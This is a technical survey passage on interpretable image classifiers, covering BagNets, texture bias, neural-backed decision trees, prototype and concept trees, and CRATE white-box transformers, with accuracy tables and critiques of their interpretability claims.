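The strength of each patch's evidence matters little. Brendel and Bethge replaced every evidence value in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the classifier just counted the patches that favoured each class. With well-chosen thresholds, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

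Patch scores are much less reliable as explanations of an ordinary vision transformer. They come from applying the final classifier to each patch's output, but the transformer does not add them up to reach its decision. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) proves that changing a single number in a transformer can make the map of patch scores highlight the object, highlight the background, or give every patch nearly the same score, all without changing the class scores.

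### Do ordinary networks also add up patches?

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They first scrambled images with a texture-synthesis program, which produces a new picture with roughly the same local features in a different arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures very hard to recognise. The test may favour VGG-16, because the program matches the internal activations of a similar network. The program does not work well for ResNets, and researchers don't fully understand why.

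Masking provides a more direct test. If covering a bicycle's wheel lowers a BagNet's score by 3 and covering its saddle lowers it by 2, covering both must lower it by 5, provided they are far enough apart. In symbols, where s is the class score, x the image and δ_i the change made by covering part i:

s(x) − s(x + δ₁ + δ₂ + …) = [s(x) − s(x + δ₁)] + [s(x) − s(x + δ₂)] + …

If a network depends on how the parts of an image fit together, covering several parts at once can change its output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from covering each part alone. Brendel and Bethge tested this by covering about a quarter of each image with a grid of plain squares, first one at a time and then all at once, and measuring how closely the summed changes correlated with the combined change. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks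 showed more, so they seem to rely more on how the parts are arranged.

BagNets also rely on many of the same image regions as ordinary networks. In another experiment, Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares of each picture, about 13% of its area, where a BagNet found the most evidence. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the BagNet. Covering the squares chosen by the best of four standard explanation methods, all with access to ResNet-50's internals, lowered it only to 0.38.

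The similarities in output are weaker evidence. BagNet-33's class scores had a 0.88 correlation with VGG-16's, compared with 0.70 for BagNet-9's, and BagNet-33 tended to make more errors on the same classes as ordinary networks. But two accurate classifiers could make more errors on the same classes even if they worked in different ways.

### Texture and shape in ImageNet

A classifier can do well on ImageNet from local evidence, without using information about how an object's parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge conclude that training on ImageNet alone does not force a network to learn about whole objects.

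Geirhos and colleagues compared how people and ResNet-50 classified images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, and 22.1% of ResNet-50's did.

They then made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The shapes mostly remain, but local texture no longer indicates the class. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same version of the dataset.

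| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Without informative textures, the gap between BagNet-33 and the more accurate ResNet-50 grows from 6.5 points to 30. The accuracy of patch-adding models on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on the textures in its photographs, and may not carry over to drawings or unfamiliar materials.

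However, classifiers can also reach high accuracy on ImageNet by means other than texture. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures scored 82.6% top-5 on ordinary photographs without further training, more than BagNet-17. Small patches can also contain more than texture, since a patch 33 pixels wide can hold a whole eye or beak. Local evidence has limits even on ordinary photographs, where BagNet-17 scored 19.6 points below ResNet-50.

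### Finding patch shortcuts

A patch shortcut is a patch that provides strong evidence for a class without showing any part of the object, like the fingers in the tench photographs. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) used a BagNet to search for such patches in street scenes. They trained BagNet-17 and a ResNet-50 to decide whether an image contained a car, and the BagNet was 96.95% accurate, compared with 97.48% for the ResNet.

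Rosenzweig and colleagues selected the 1% of patches with the most evidence for "car", then used a hand-labelled map of each scene to discard any patch that contained part of a car. Many of the remaining patches showed plants, buildings or rubbish (including trash cans), and others showed kerbs. They then copied each patch to many other positions in the same image and checked whether the ResNet's answer changed. They report that the patches had a significant effect on the ResNet, so a BagNet can help find weaknesses in a model whose internals are inaccessible.

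### Later models that add up patches

BagNets suit medical images because many signs of disease are small. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a BagNet to detect early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They added an L1 penalty on the evidence from each patch, so most patches contribute almost nothing. The model was 90.6% accurate, comparable to ResNet-50, though always answering "healthy" would have scored about 74%. Eye doctors had marked damage in 96.0% of the regions the model highlighted.

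Six eye doctors, three of whom co-wrote the paper, also tried the system. With the highlighted patches, their accuracy on mild cases improved by 17.5% and they worked about 25% faster. This suggests that knowing where the evidence is can help even without knowing why it counts as evidence.

Other patch-based models have had mixed results:

| Patch-based model | Task | Patch-based | Ordinary network |
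|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | diabetic eye disease, five grades | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| BagNet-33 | macular degeneration, six grades | 74.5% | 78.2% |
| MedicalPatchNet | chest X-rays, 14 labels | AUROC 0.902 | AUROC 0.911 |
| MedicalPatchNet | everyday photographs, 20 classes | AUROC 0.959 | AUROC 0.974 |
| Hindered Transformer | ImageNet | 75.0% | 83.6% |

The two BagNet-33 results come from *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025). Macular degeneration often causes larger areas of damage, which may explain why small patches did worse there. Adding an attention layer after the BagNet raised accuracy on that task to 76.8%. But attention mixes information from different patches before the model averages the evidence, so the score of a highlighted area may come from another part of the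 image.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, cut each X-ray into 64 separate squares, scored each square with the same deep network, and averaged the scores. The model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it) was close to an ordinary network's. Pneumonia was the main exception, with an AUROC of 0.815 using 64-pixel squares and 0.906 using 256-pixel squares. On everyday photographs, the AUROC gap was small, but the patch model detected only 64.0% of the objects present, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that the network scoring each square is still a black box.

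Adding up patches works well when the subject is mostly texture. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) reports 91.5% accuracy from 256 patches per trunk when the model learns how much weight to give each patch. A simple majority vote was 0.42 percentage points less accurate.

The most accurate of these models on ImageNet is the Hindered Transformer, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) introduced in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. Unlike an ordinary vision transformer, it processes each patch separately and uses attention only to add the patches' information to a shared summary. The class score therefore splits into one contribution per patch. But the attention weights depend on all the patches, so changing one patch can alter another's contribution, which cannot happen in a BagNet.

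The version that reached 75.0% accuracy also merges neighbouring patches in later layers and divides each merged contribution equally among them, which makes the map less precise. Without merging, accuracy was 71.5%. In a smaller model, merging patches with learned 3×3 filters raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but these filters mix information from neighbouring patches, so the evidence can no longer be cleanly separated by patch.

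## Does a decision tree on top of a neural network make it transparent?

A BagNet shows where its evidence lies but uses a black box to score each patch. Neural-backed decision trees instead make the final step, from features to a class, readable. Trees trained on pixels reached at most 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even in a deep forest. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) gave a tree the features of a trained network. They report that this matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary networks while making them more interpretable, and conclude that neither accuracy nor interpretability requires sacrificing the other.

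### Building a tree from the last layer

The last layer of an ordinary network takes weighted sums of the backbone's features x, so each class k has a row of weights w_k and the score w_k · x. Wan and colleagues reuse these rows to build the tree:

1. A program rescales each row to length 1, merges the two most similar rows into a group, and keeps merging rows and groups until only one group is left. The merges form a binary tree with one class at each leaf, called the induced hierarchy.
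2. Each inner node gets the average of the weight rows of all the classes below it.
3. At each node, the program multiplies the features by each child's weights, adds up the products, and converts the two sums into probabilities with softmax.
4. It multiplies the probabilities along the path to each leaf and picks the most probable leaf.

Suppose a network has only two features and four classes, and an image has the features (0.025, 0.5).

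| Class | Weights | Ordinary score | Probability within its pair | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1) | 0.6 | 73% | 40% |
| dog | (4, −1) | −0.4 | 27% | 15% |
| truck | (−4, 3) | 1.4 | 95% | 43% |
| ship | (−4, −3) | −1.6 | 5% | 2% |

The rows for cat and dog point in similar directions, so they merge first, followed by truck and ship. The average row is (4, 0) for the animals and (−4, 0) for the vehicles. Their scores are 0.1 and −0.1, so the root gives the animals 55% and the vehicles 45%. Multiplying these by the probabilities within each pair makes "truck" the most likely class.

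Hard inference, which follows the more probable branch at every node, would have taken the animal branch and ended at "cat". Wan and colleagues prefer the soft rule because it can recover from an uncertain early decision. But, as with Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, the path alone doesn't explain the answer, because the path to "truck" starts with the less probable branch at the root.

Ordinary training separates the classes from one another but not the averages of groups. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further, or again from scratch, with a tree supervision loss:

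loss = β · (−log p_ordinary) + ω · (−log p_path)

Here p_ordinary is the probability that the ordinary last layer gives the correct class, and p_path is the probability of the tree path to that class. If the image shows a truck, these are 60% and 43%, so the two loss terms are 0.51 and 0.85 before weighting. The weight ω starts at zero and grows during training, while β shrinks, because the tree term slows learning when the class weights are still nearly meaningless. The extra loss raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with a tree on CIFAR-100 from 61.93% to 77.09%.

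### Accuracy with and without the tree

The extra loss changes the whole network, including the backbone, so the fairest baseline is a network trained with the same loss but run with its ordinary last layer. Wan and colleagues tested this baseline on two of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Ordinary network | Trained with the tree loss, run without the tree | Run with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
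| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.97% | – | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 97.62% | – | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.76% | – | 61.26% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | – | 76.60% |

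The tree is at most 0.63 points less accurate than the ordinary network, and on CIFAR-100 it is about one point more accurate. Against the fairer baseline, the gain on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 0.1 points, and on Tiny-ImageNet the tree is 2.3 points less accurate with ResNet-18 and 0.8 points less accurate with WideResNet. The improvement therefore seems to come from the extra training loss, not the tree. The ResNet-18 result on ImageNet is weak evidence either way, because its baseline is about nine points below the usual 69.8%.

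Following a single path of most probable branches requires hard inference, which lowers accuracy further on the harder datasets. The drop is 2.8 points with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 points with WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet.

Earlier combinations of trees and networks often lost much more accuracy. Wan and colleagues report that one of them, XOC, reduced a ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet from 78.31% to 60.77%. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary decision tree grown on ResNet-18 features scored 64.45%, and OC1, the older method for oblique trees, scored 38.67%. Taking the tree from the network's weights works better than growing one from the data.

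The neural-backed tree's reported 15-point lead on ImageNet over its strongest rival, NofE, comes mostly from a better backbone. NofE was built on AlexNet and raised AlexNet's accuracy from 56.55% to 61.29%, almost exactly what the neural-backed tree reached with ResNet-18.

### What the headline percentages compare

Several percentages in the abstract and conclusion of *NBDT* are easy to misread. "Match (0.15%)" means that the tree's accuracy is within 0.15% of the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and "outperform (1%+)" means that it is at least 1% higher on CIFAR-100. The improvement of "up to 2%" is for the original network run without its tree.

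The largest figure, 16%, comes from a test on unfamiliar classes rather than from ordinary classification. Wan and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on Tiny-ImageNet pictures of classes they had not been trained on, such as new kinds of animal, to check whether one node of the tree sent each picture to the correct broad group. For carnivores against hoofed animals, the node was right 67.78% of the time and the ordinary network 51.37%. On three other pairs of groups, the node was 8 to 9 points more accurate.

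The node probably had an easier task, because it chose between two groups while the ordinary network chose among all ten CIFAR-10 classes and could answer "frog" or "truck", which belong to neither group. On one pair the ordinary network scored 45.50%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two groups, which suggests that such answers counted as errors.

### What the tree leaves closed

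A neural-backed tree replaces only the last layer, so the rest of the network remains a black box. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the last layer has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights.

The tree also adds no information about the image. As Wan and colleagues point out, each inner node's score is the average of the ordinary scores of the classes below it. In the example, the animal score of 0.1 is the average of 0.6 for cat and −0.4 for dog. Their program therefore needs only the network's class scores and does not use the features separately. A node that appears to test whether the image shows an animal actually compares the average score of some classes with the average score of others.

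Wan and colleagues guess the names of the nodes after the tree is built. They look up the classes below a node in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, and take the most specific category that contains them all, so a node above cat and dog is named "mammal". This fails when the tree groups classes by something other than category, such as pencils and wires by their shape or fish and boats by the water around them.

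Wan and colleagues tested some of their guesses about what a tree's nodes do. The root of one CIFAR-10 tree seemed to separate animals from vehicles, so they tried it on animals and vehicles from CIFAR-100 that the network had not been trained on. The root sent 80% to 95% of them the expected way. This is good evidence for what the node does on those images, but it doesn't show which visual features the node relies on. Another tree, from a less accurate network, put airplanes, cats and frogs in one group. Wan and colleagues infer that more accurate networks have more sensible trees, but they compared only two networks.

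### What the path can show

Wan and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which a model is interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a large mistake. The path through the tree helps by showing whether the uncertainty was between animals and vehicles or only between two breeds of dog. In their survey, people recognised more wrong predictions from paths than from heat maps.

An image's path through the tree can also reveal that the network relies on misleading cues. When a tree trained on CIFAR-10 was given photographs of seashores, it sent 88% of them to a node for vehicles in blue surroundings. It classified most as "ship" although none contained a ship, apparently because the network relied on the water.

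Another use is finding ambiguous labels. If a picture contains two animals from different classes, the decision between those classes may be close to even while every other decision on the path is more than 96% certain. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for such paths, and about half of the top images they show contain several objects that could each justify a label. The top images from an ordinary ResNet-18 were less ambiguous. The sample is small, however. The tree also needs only class scores, so someone could run the same search on an ordinary network's outputs by grouping its classes in the same way.

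### Image patches at the nodes

Some later trees put a picture at each node instead of a guessed name. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree. Each of its nodes stores a prototype, a list of features that represents a small part of an image. A ResNet-50 turns the photograph into a 7×7 grid of such lists, and the node finds the list closest to its prototype. If the distance between them is d, the image goes right with probability e^(−d), which is 90% for a distance of 0.1 and 14% for 2. After training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images, so a reader can look at it.

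On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, a tree with about 200 prototypes scored 82.2%. Following only the most probable path hardly changed the score, and a path averaged about eight decisions. On a set of 196 car types, a single tree scored 86.6%. Averaging five trees raised the scores to 87.2% for birds and 91.5% for cars, but a reader then has to follow up to 45 decisions for one bird.

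These trees are easier to follow than a list of unnamed weights, but the pictures in them can be misleading. Nauta and colleagues found a node that used a green leaf to separate two birds, and they acknowledge that it is not always clear why a patch gets a high similarity score for a prototype. Prototypes near the root were sometimes especially unclear. A cell of the ResNet-50 grid can also depend on pixels far outside the patch shown, unlike a BagNet patch.

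*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) criticises prototype models because people often can't predict which patches the model will treat as similar, and it questions whether a very deep tree is interpretable. Its model represents each class by five features from a shared set of 50 and adds them up to get the class's score. For each image, the model arranges the features it found into a shallow tree, strongest first. Two species of cowbird share all but one feature, which responds to a red eye. If the eye is too pale to see, the model can return a group of similar black birds instead of a single species.

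This model scored 75.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 85.3% on the birds, compared with 86.6%. A much simpler final step therefore lowers accuracy by about one point. The features still come from a deep network, and a person has to use heat maps to work out what each one detects.

Decision trees built on vision transformers have outperformed the transformers themselves. *ViTree* (Lao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists 91.2% accuracy on the birds for the transformer alone, 91.6% for the earlier tree ViT-NeT, and 92.0% for its own tree. But neither tree makes the whole decision. According to slides for *ViT-NeT* (Kim, Ko and Nam, 2022), its leaves add features taken directly from the transformer, and extra neural layers transform the patches between nodes. ViTree selects one visible patch at each step and follows a single path, but small neural networks combine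 the patches, and the final answer mixes the tree's prediction with the transformer's. A reader can see which patches ViTree selected, but not how they changed the answer.

### Words at the nodes

A more direct solution is to give each node a meaning before training. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) does this with CLIP, a network that places images and phrases in the same feature space so that matching ones lie close together. Each node has a short list of phrases, such as "fur texture" or "pointed ears", and chooses a branch using a weighted sum of their similarities to the image. Wang and Paschke also tested a version without phrases, which is roughly a neural-backed decision tree.

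| Benchmark | Weighted sum of CLIP features | Tree without phrases | Tree with phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.75% | 94.67% | 92.26% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 94.52% | 93.73% | 85.44% |
| CUB (birds) | 72.40% | 72.14% | 65.79% |

Adding the tree lowers accuracy by less than one point, and tying its decisions to phrases lowers it by another 2.4 to 8.3 points. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that the trade-off between accuracy and transparency has disappeared. The neural-backed tree keeps its accuracy partly because its nodes don't have to mean anything. On CIFAR-10, even grouping the classes at random gave 90.82% accuracy with phrases, against 91.00% for a hierarchy built by Wan and colleagues' method. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, random grouping lowered accuracy by about ten points.

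On ImageNet, the tree with phrases scored 72.88%, and a weighted sum of the features scored almost the same, 73.03%. However, a tree with random dictionary phrases reached 69.61%. Each similarity is a weighted sum of CLIP's 512 features, so enough phrases will preserve most of the information in those features, whatever the phrases mean. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that the model uses the phrases as a reader would understand them. Some phrases on correct paths were plainly wrong, such as "child-sized cleaning tool" for a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk.

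A tree can also have plain-English questions at its nodes, which a vision-language model answers. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) compared such trees with asking the model directly for the class. The trees did worse in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. With GPT-4o, an older model, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.5% to 34.6% on MNIST. The models could often identify which attributes a class should have but failed to recognise them in the picture, and a wrong answer near the root permanently ruled out the correct class. Newer models would probably answer more of the questions correctly.

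## Are transformers derived from a compression objective as accurate as ordinary ones?

A neural-backed decision tree makes only a network's last step readable. Yi Ma's group at Berkeley and its collaborators have worked on the backbone instead. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) started from a measure of how compactly a network describes an image and derived CRATE, a vision transformer whose layers should each improve that measure. They call CRATE "fully mathematically interpretable".

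### The coding rate

Like any vision transformer, CRATE represents each patch of the image as a list of d numbers, called a token. The N tokens form the columns of a table Z. The coding rate estimates how many bits it takes to store this table to within a small error ε:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(Nε²)) ZZᵀ)

ZZᵀ is a d×d table of how the tokens spread out, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and det is the determinant. This determinant is the product, over d perpendicular directions, of 1 plus the scaled spread of the tokens in each direction. The rate is therefore low when the tokens lie along a few directions and high when they spread evenly over many.

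Suppose each token has two numbers and ε is 1. If every token is (1, 0), the determinant is 3 × 1 and the rate is ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. If half the tokens are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the determinant is 2 × 2 and the rate is 1 bit.

Rate reduction is the rate of the whole collection minus the size-weighted average rate of its groups. In the second case, each group lies along a single direction and has a rate of 0.79, so the reduction is 0.21. If both groups consisted of (1, 0), the reduction would be zero. Maximising the rate reduction makes each group compact and pushes different groups into perpendicular directions.

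The formula is based on tokens with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Huang (2026) objects in *PRISM*, a report on language models, that the noise in real data is far from Gaussian.

### ReduNet

ReduNet, the predecessor of CRATE, applied rate reduction directly, with the classes as groups. Each layer moves the features z a small step η in the direction that most increases the rate reduction ΔR:

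z_next = z + η∇ΔR

Its designers computed each layer's weights from the training data by formula, one layer at a time. They did not use the usual procedure, backpropagation, which works backwards from the final error to adjust all the layers.

ReduNet is the purest example of the approach, but it was not accurate enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in a longer version of their paper that direct implementations have not been competitive on large real-world datasets. One obstacle is that computing the gradient of R(Z) requires inverting a large matrix at every step.

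### How the objective becomes a layer

CRATE has a different objective, called sparse rate reduction:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

The first term rewards variety among the tokens. The second measures how much storage they need in K subspaces, which are small sets of directions given by matrices U₁ to U_K. It equals R(U₁ᵀZ) + … + R(U_KᵀZ), the sum of the coding rates after projecting the tokens onto each subspace. The third term counts the nonzero entries of Z, weighted by λ. The formula doesn't use class labels.

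Yu and colleagues then built CRATE by unrolling an optimiser, which means building a network whose layers carry out the successive steps of an algorithm. The twelve-step sparse code on scattering coefficients is an earlier example of unrolling. Each CRATE layer has two steps.

The first step should lower the storage cost Rᶜ. The exact gradient contains a matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues replaced it with an approximation. Leaving out constants, the step is

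Z′ = Z + Σ_k U_k (U_kᵀZ) softmax((U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ))

The network projects every token onto subspace k, blends the projected tokens as ordinary attention does, and uses U_k to map the blend back to the full space. Each subspace therefore acts as one unit, or head, of an attention layer. An ordinary head learns three separate matrices, two for comparing tokens and one for the content it blends, but the derivation uses the same matrix for all three.

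The second step replaces the small feed-forward network that normally follows attention:

Z_next = max(0, Z′ + ηDᵀ(Z′ − DZ′) − ηλ)

This step performs one round of sparse coding with a dictionary D and sets small entries to zero. Yu and colleagues use it to avoid calculating the gradient of R(Z). If the columns of D are nearly perpendicular, rewriting the tokens in terms of D hardly changes R(Z), so the step only has to make the tokens sparser.

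Each layer has its own subspaces and dictionary, learned by backpropagation. Sparse rate reduction determines the form of the layers, but the training loss measures only classification errors.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CRATE-α, a later version of the network with a larger second step. The table compares both versions with ordinary vision transformers (ViTs). The networks in the lower two rows were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

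| Training data | Derived network | Vision transformer | Accuracy gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | CRATE-Tiny, 6.1 million parameters: 66.7% | ViT-Tiny, 5.7 million: 71.5% | 4.8 | 1.17 |
| ImageNet only | CRATE-Base, 22.8 million: 70.8% | ViT-Small, 22.1 million: 72.4% | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet-21K first | CRATE-α-Base, 72 million: 81.2% | ViT-Base, 87 million: 84.0% | 2.8 | 1.18 |
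| ImageNet-21K first | CRATE-α-Large, about 254 million: 84.6% | ViT-Large, about 305 million: 85.2% | 0.6 | 1.04 |

These gaps are much smaller than those for gates, rules or trees trained on pixels. The upper two rows understate CRATE's gap, however, because their baselines are weak. ViT-Small scored below ResNet-50, which reached 76.1%, 5.3 points more than CRATE-Base. CRATE-Large has more than three times as many parameters as CRATE-Base but scored only half a point higher, at 71.3%.

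The last row compares the most closely matched networks. Yang and colleagues gave CRATE-α-Large images of 336×336 pixels to approximate the ViT's setup, and the two networks needed similar amounts of computation. The CRATE-α-Base result came from 224×224 images, so the 2.8-point gap may be partly due to the smaller input. Yang and colleagues got their highest score, 85.1%, by cutting the image into patches of 8×8 pixels, which took about four times as much computation in pretraining as 14×14 patches.

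CRATE-α is also accurate on small photographs after the same pretraining. A large version with 14×14 patches scored 99.10% on CIFAR-10 and 92.57% on CIFAR-100. The pretrained vision transformer in *AdapterTune* scored 98.9% and 91.2%.

### What the improvements changed

Yang and colleagues made three changes to the sparse-coding step, and measured each on a base-size network with 32×32 patches:

| Version | ImageNet accuracy |
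|---|---|
| CRATE, with the same pretraining | 68.5% |
| dictionary four times as wide, two coding steps | 73.8% |
| a second dictionary to turn the code back into tokens | 75.8% |
| the result added to the original tokens | 76.5% |

The wider dictionary brought the largest gain and kept the layer's mathematical meaning, since the layer still computes a sparse code A and reconstructs the tokens as DA. With the second dictionary, D̂, the layer loses that meaning, because D̂A need not resemble the tokens that A encodes. Freeing the matrix W had the same effect in the scattering network of Zarka and colleagues.

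With all three changes, the layer is close to the one it was meant to replace. If it took one coding step instead of two, its output would be

Z′ + D̂ max(0, ηDᵀZ′ − ηλ)

An ordinary feed-forward block has exactly this form. It takes weighted sums, replaces negative values with zero, takes weighted sums again and adds the result to its input. Yang and colleagues maintain that their changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability, but the design now differs from an ordinary transformer mainly in the shared matrix in each attention head.

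### Do the layers compress?

CRATE has a stated objective, so anyone can measure whether its layers improve that objective. Yu and colleagues did this with 1,000 ImageNet images. In most layers of a trained CRATE-Small, the storage needed for the features and the share of nonzero entries both fell, although the last layer was less sparse. An untrained network did much worse, so the effect depends on the learned subspaces and dictionaries.

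Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the derivation of the attention step. The storage cost is a sum of logarithms, which Hu and colleagues expand as a series. For a small spread s,

log(1 + s) ≈ s − s²/2

A smaller s lowers the first term but raises the second, −s²/2. CRATE's attention step leaves out the first term and lowers only the second, so it increases s. If s rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the second term falls from −0.125 to −0.18 as intended, but the logarithm, which the step is meant to reduce, rises from 0.41 to 0.47.

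They confirmed this in a simplified network of 12 attention steps with random subspaces and random tokens. The storage needed rose at every layer. It fell with the exact gradient but rose with both terms of the series, so restoring the missing term was not enough to reduce it.

This is consistent with the measurements of Yu and colleagues, because the tokens pass through both an attention step and a sparse-coding step between one layer's measurement and the next. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sparse-coding step, which sets negative values to zero, does much of the compressing.

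In their tests of complete networks on CIFAR, the full objective improved almost steadily over the first nine of twelve layers in untrained networks, then got worse. During training, it got worse at nearly every layer, even though the networks were learning to classify. Yu and colleagues had found that training improved compression and sparsity, but they measured the two separately and left out the term for overall variety.

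The second discrepancy is in the code. According to the derivation, the matrix that maps each head's blend back should be U_k, but CRATE uses a separate, freely learned matrix instead. Hu and colleagues trained several alternatives from scratch:

| Matrix that maps the blends back | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| U, as derived | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| random and never trained | 80.73% | – |
| U, with the step's sign reversed so that it compresses | 81.52% | 55.11% |
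| none (the identity matrix) | 83.18% | – |
| U, with rows and columns swapped | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| freely learned, as in CRATE | 86.67% | 62.40% |

The network that follows the derivation is the least accurate, scoring 9.8 points below the actual CRATE on CIFAR-10 and 19 points below it on CIFAR-100. Even a fixed random matrix works better. CRATE's extra matrices increase its parameters from 3.9 to 5.7 million, but size can't explain the whole difference, because swapping rows and columns recovers most of it without adding parameters. These are small networks without pretraining, so the gaps could be different on ImageNet. CRATE's ImageNet scores, however, come from the version with the free matrix.

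Other results from the same study support the objective. Reversing the sign, which makes the attention step compress as intended, raised accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 on CIFAR-100. Across 64 trained networks, those with better values of the objective tended to have a smaller difference between training and validation loss. The correlation was moderate, about 0.4, but higher overall than for any of 22 other measures. Adding the objective to the training loss improved every variant, though for CRATE itself the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.12 points, or 12 images out of 10,000.

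CRATE's designers seem not to have published a direct reply. Their textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), repeats the general position that deep networks, including ordinary transformers, can be interpreted as algorithms that compress data step by step. In the original paper, they described each part of CRATE as arguably the simplest choice, which others could replace with anything that plays the same role. That answers the objection to one approximation but does not address the finding that less faithful versions are more accurate.

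### Attention without comparing pairs

Several of CRATE's designers also worked on a network that avoids the disputed approximation. *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) uses a theorem that puts an upper limit on the coding rate. The limit depends only on the average squared value of the tokens along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and its gradient can be computed without a matrix inverse or a truncated series.

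The resulting attention layer gives each token a degree of membership in each of several groups. For each group, it measures the tokens' average squared value along each direction, and it shrinks the tokens most along directions where this average is small. In a simple case, an average of x shrinks the component along that direction by a fraction 1/(1 + x), which is 10% when x is 9 and 80% when x is 0.25. The layer never compares two tokens, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the computation in ordinary attention grows with the square of that number.

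When the designers measured the compression objective in a trained network, it improved from layer to layer. This is better evidence for the derivation than CRATE has, but the theorem requires perpendicular directions, which the designers do not enforce in practice. The derivation covers only the attention layers, and most of the rest of the design comes from XCiT, an existing transformer. The designers describe the accuracy as competitive with networks that use ordinary attention, and say they did not aim to beat highly engineered designs.

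Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* that this network can force a token into a subspace where it doesn't belong, because it assigns tokens to groups by how well they fit each group's subspace. When they let the network learn the assignment separately, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.08 to 1.45 points. They also prove that a kind of gated attention already in use is a special case of their layer, so this derivation, too, produces a standard component.

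### An attention-only version

In August 2026, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, removed the dictionary altogether. They moved the term for overall variety into the training loss and derived the layers from the other two terms. Besides the tokens Z, the network keeps a sparse copy V and a running total W of the differences between the two. Each layer updates them in turn:

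1. Z becomes (1 − a − b)Z + a·attention(Z) + b(V − W).
2. V becomes max(0, Z + W − t), where t is a threshold.
3. W becomes W + Z − V.

The factor in front of Z shrinks the tokens slightly, which corresponds to the first term of the series that CRATE's attention step leaves out. The coefficients start at values from the derivation, and training then adjusts them.

During self-supervised training, which used no labels, the network learned to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture while keeping its outputs spread evenly in all directions. Bai and colleagues then froze the network and trained a weighted sum of its features on the labels.

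| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 21.4 million | 89.18% | 63.56% |
| Attention-only, 2026 | 14.4 million | 88.88% | 63.54% |
| Earlier attention-only design, 2025 | 14.4 million | 84.20% | 57.48% |

The new design is within 0.3 points of CRATE's accuracy with a third fewer parameters. When both networks instead trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and then on all the CIFAR labels, the new one scored 95.25% on CIFAR-10 and 80.26% on CIFAR-100, about 0.8 points below CRATE on each. The comparison does not include an ordinary transformer with the same self-supervised training, so it shows only that the simplification loses little accuracy.

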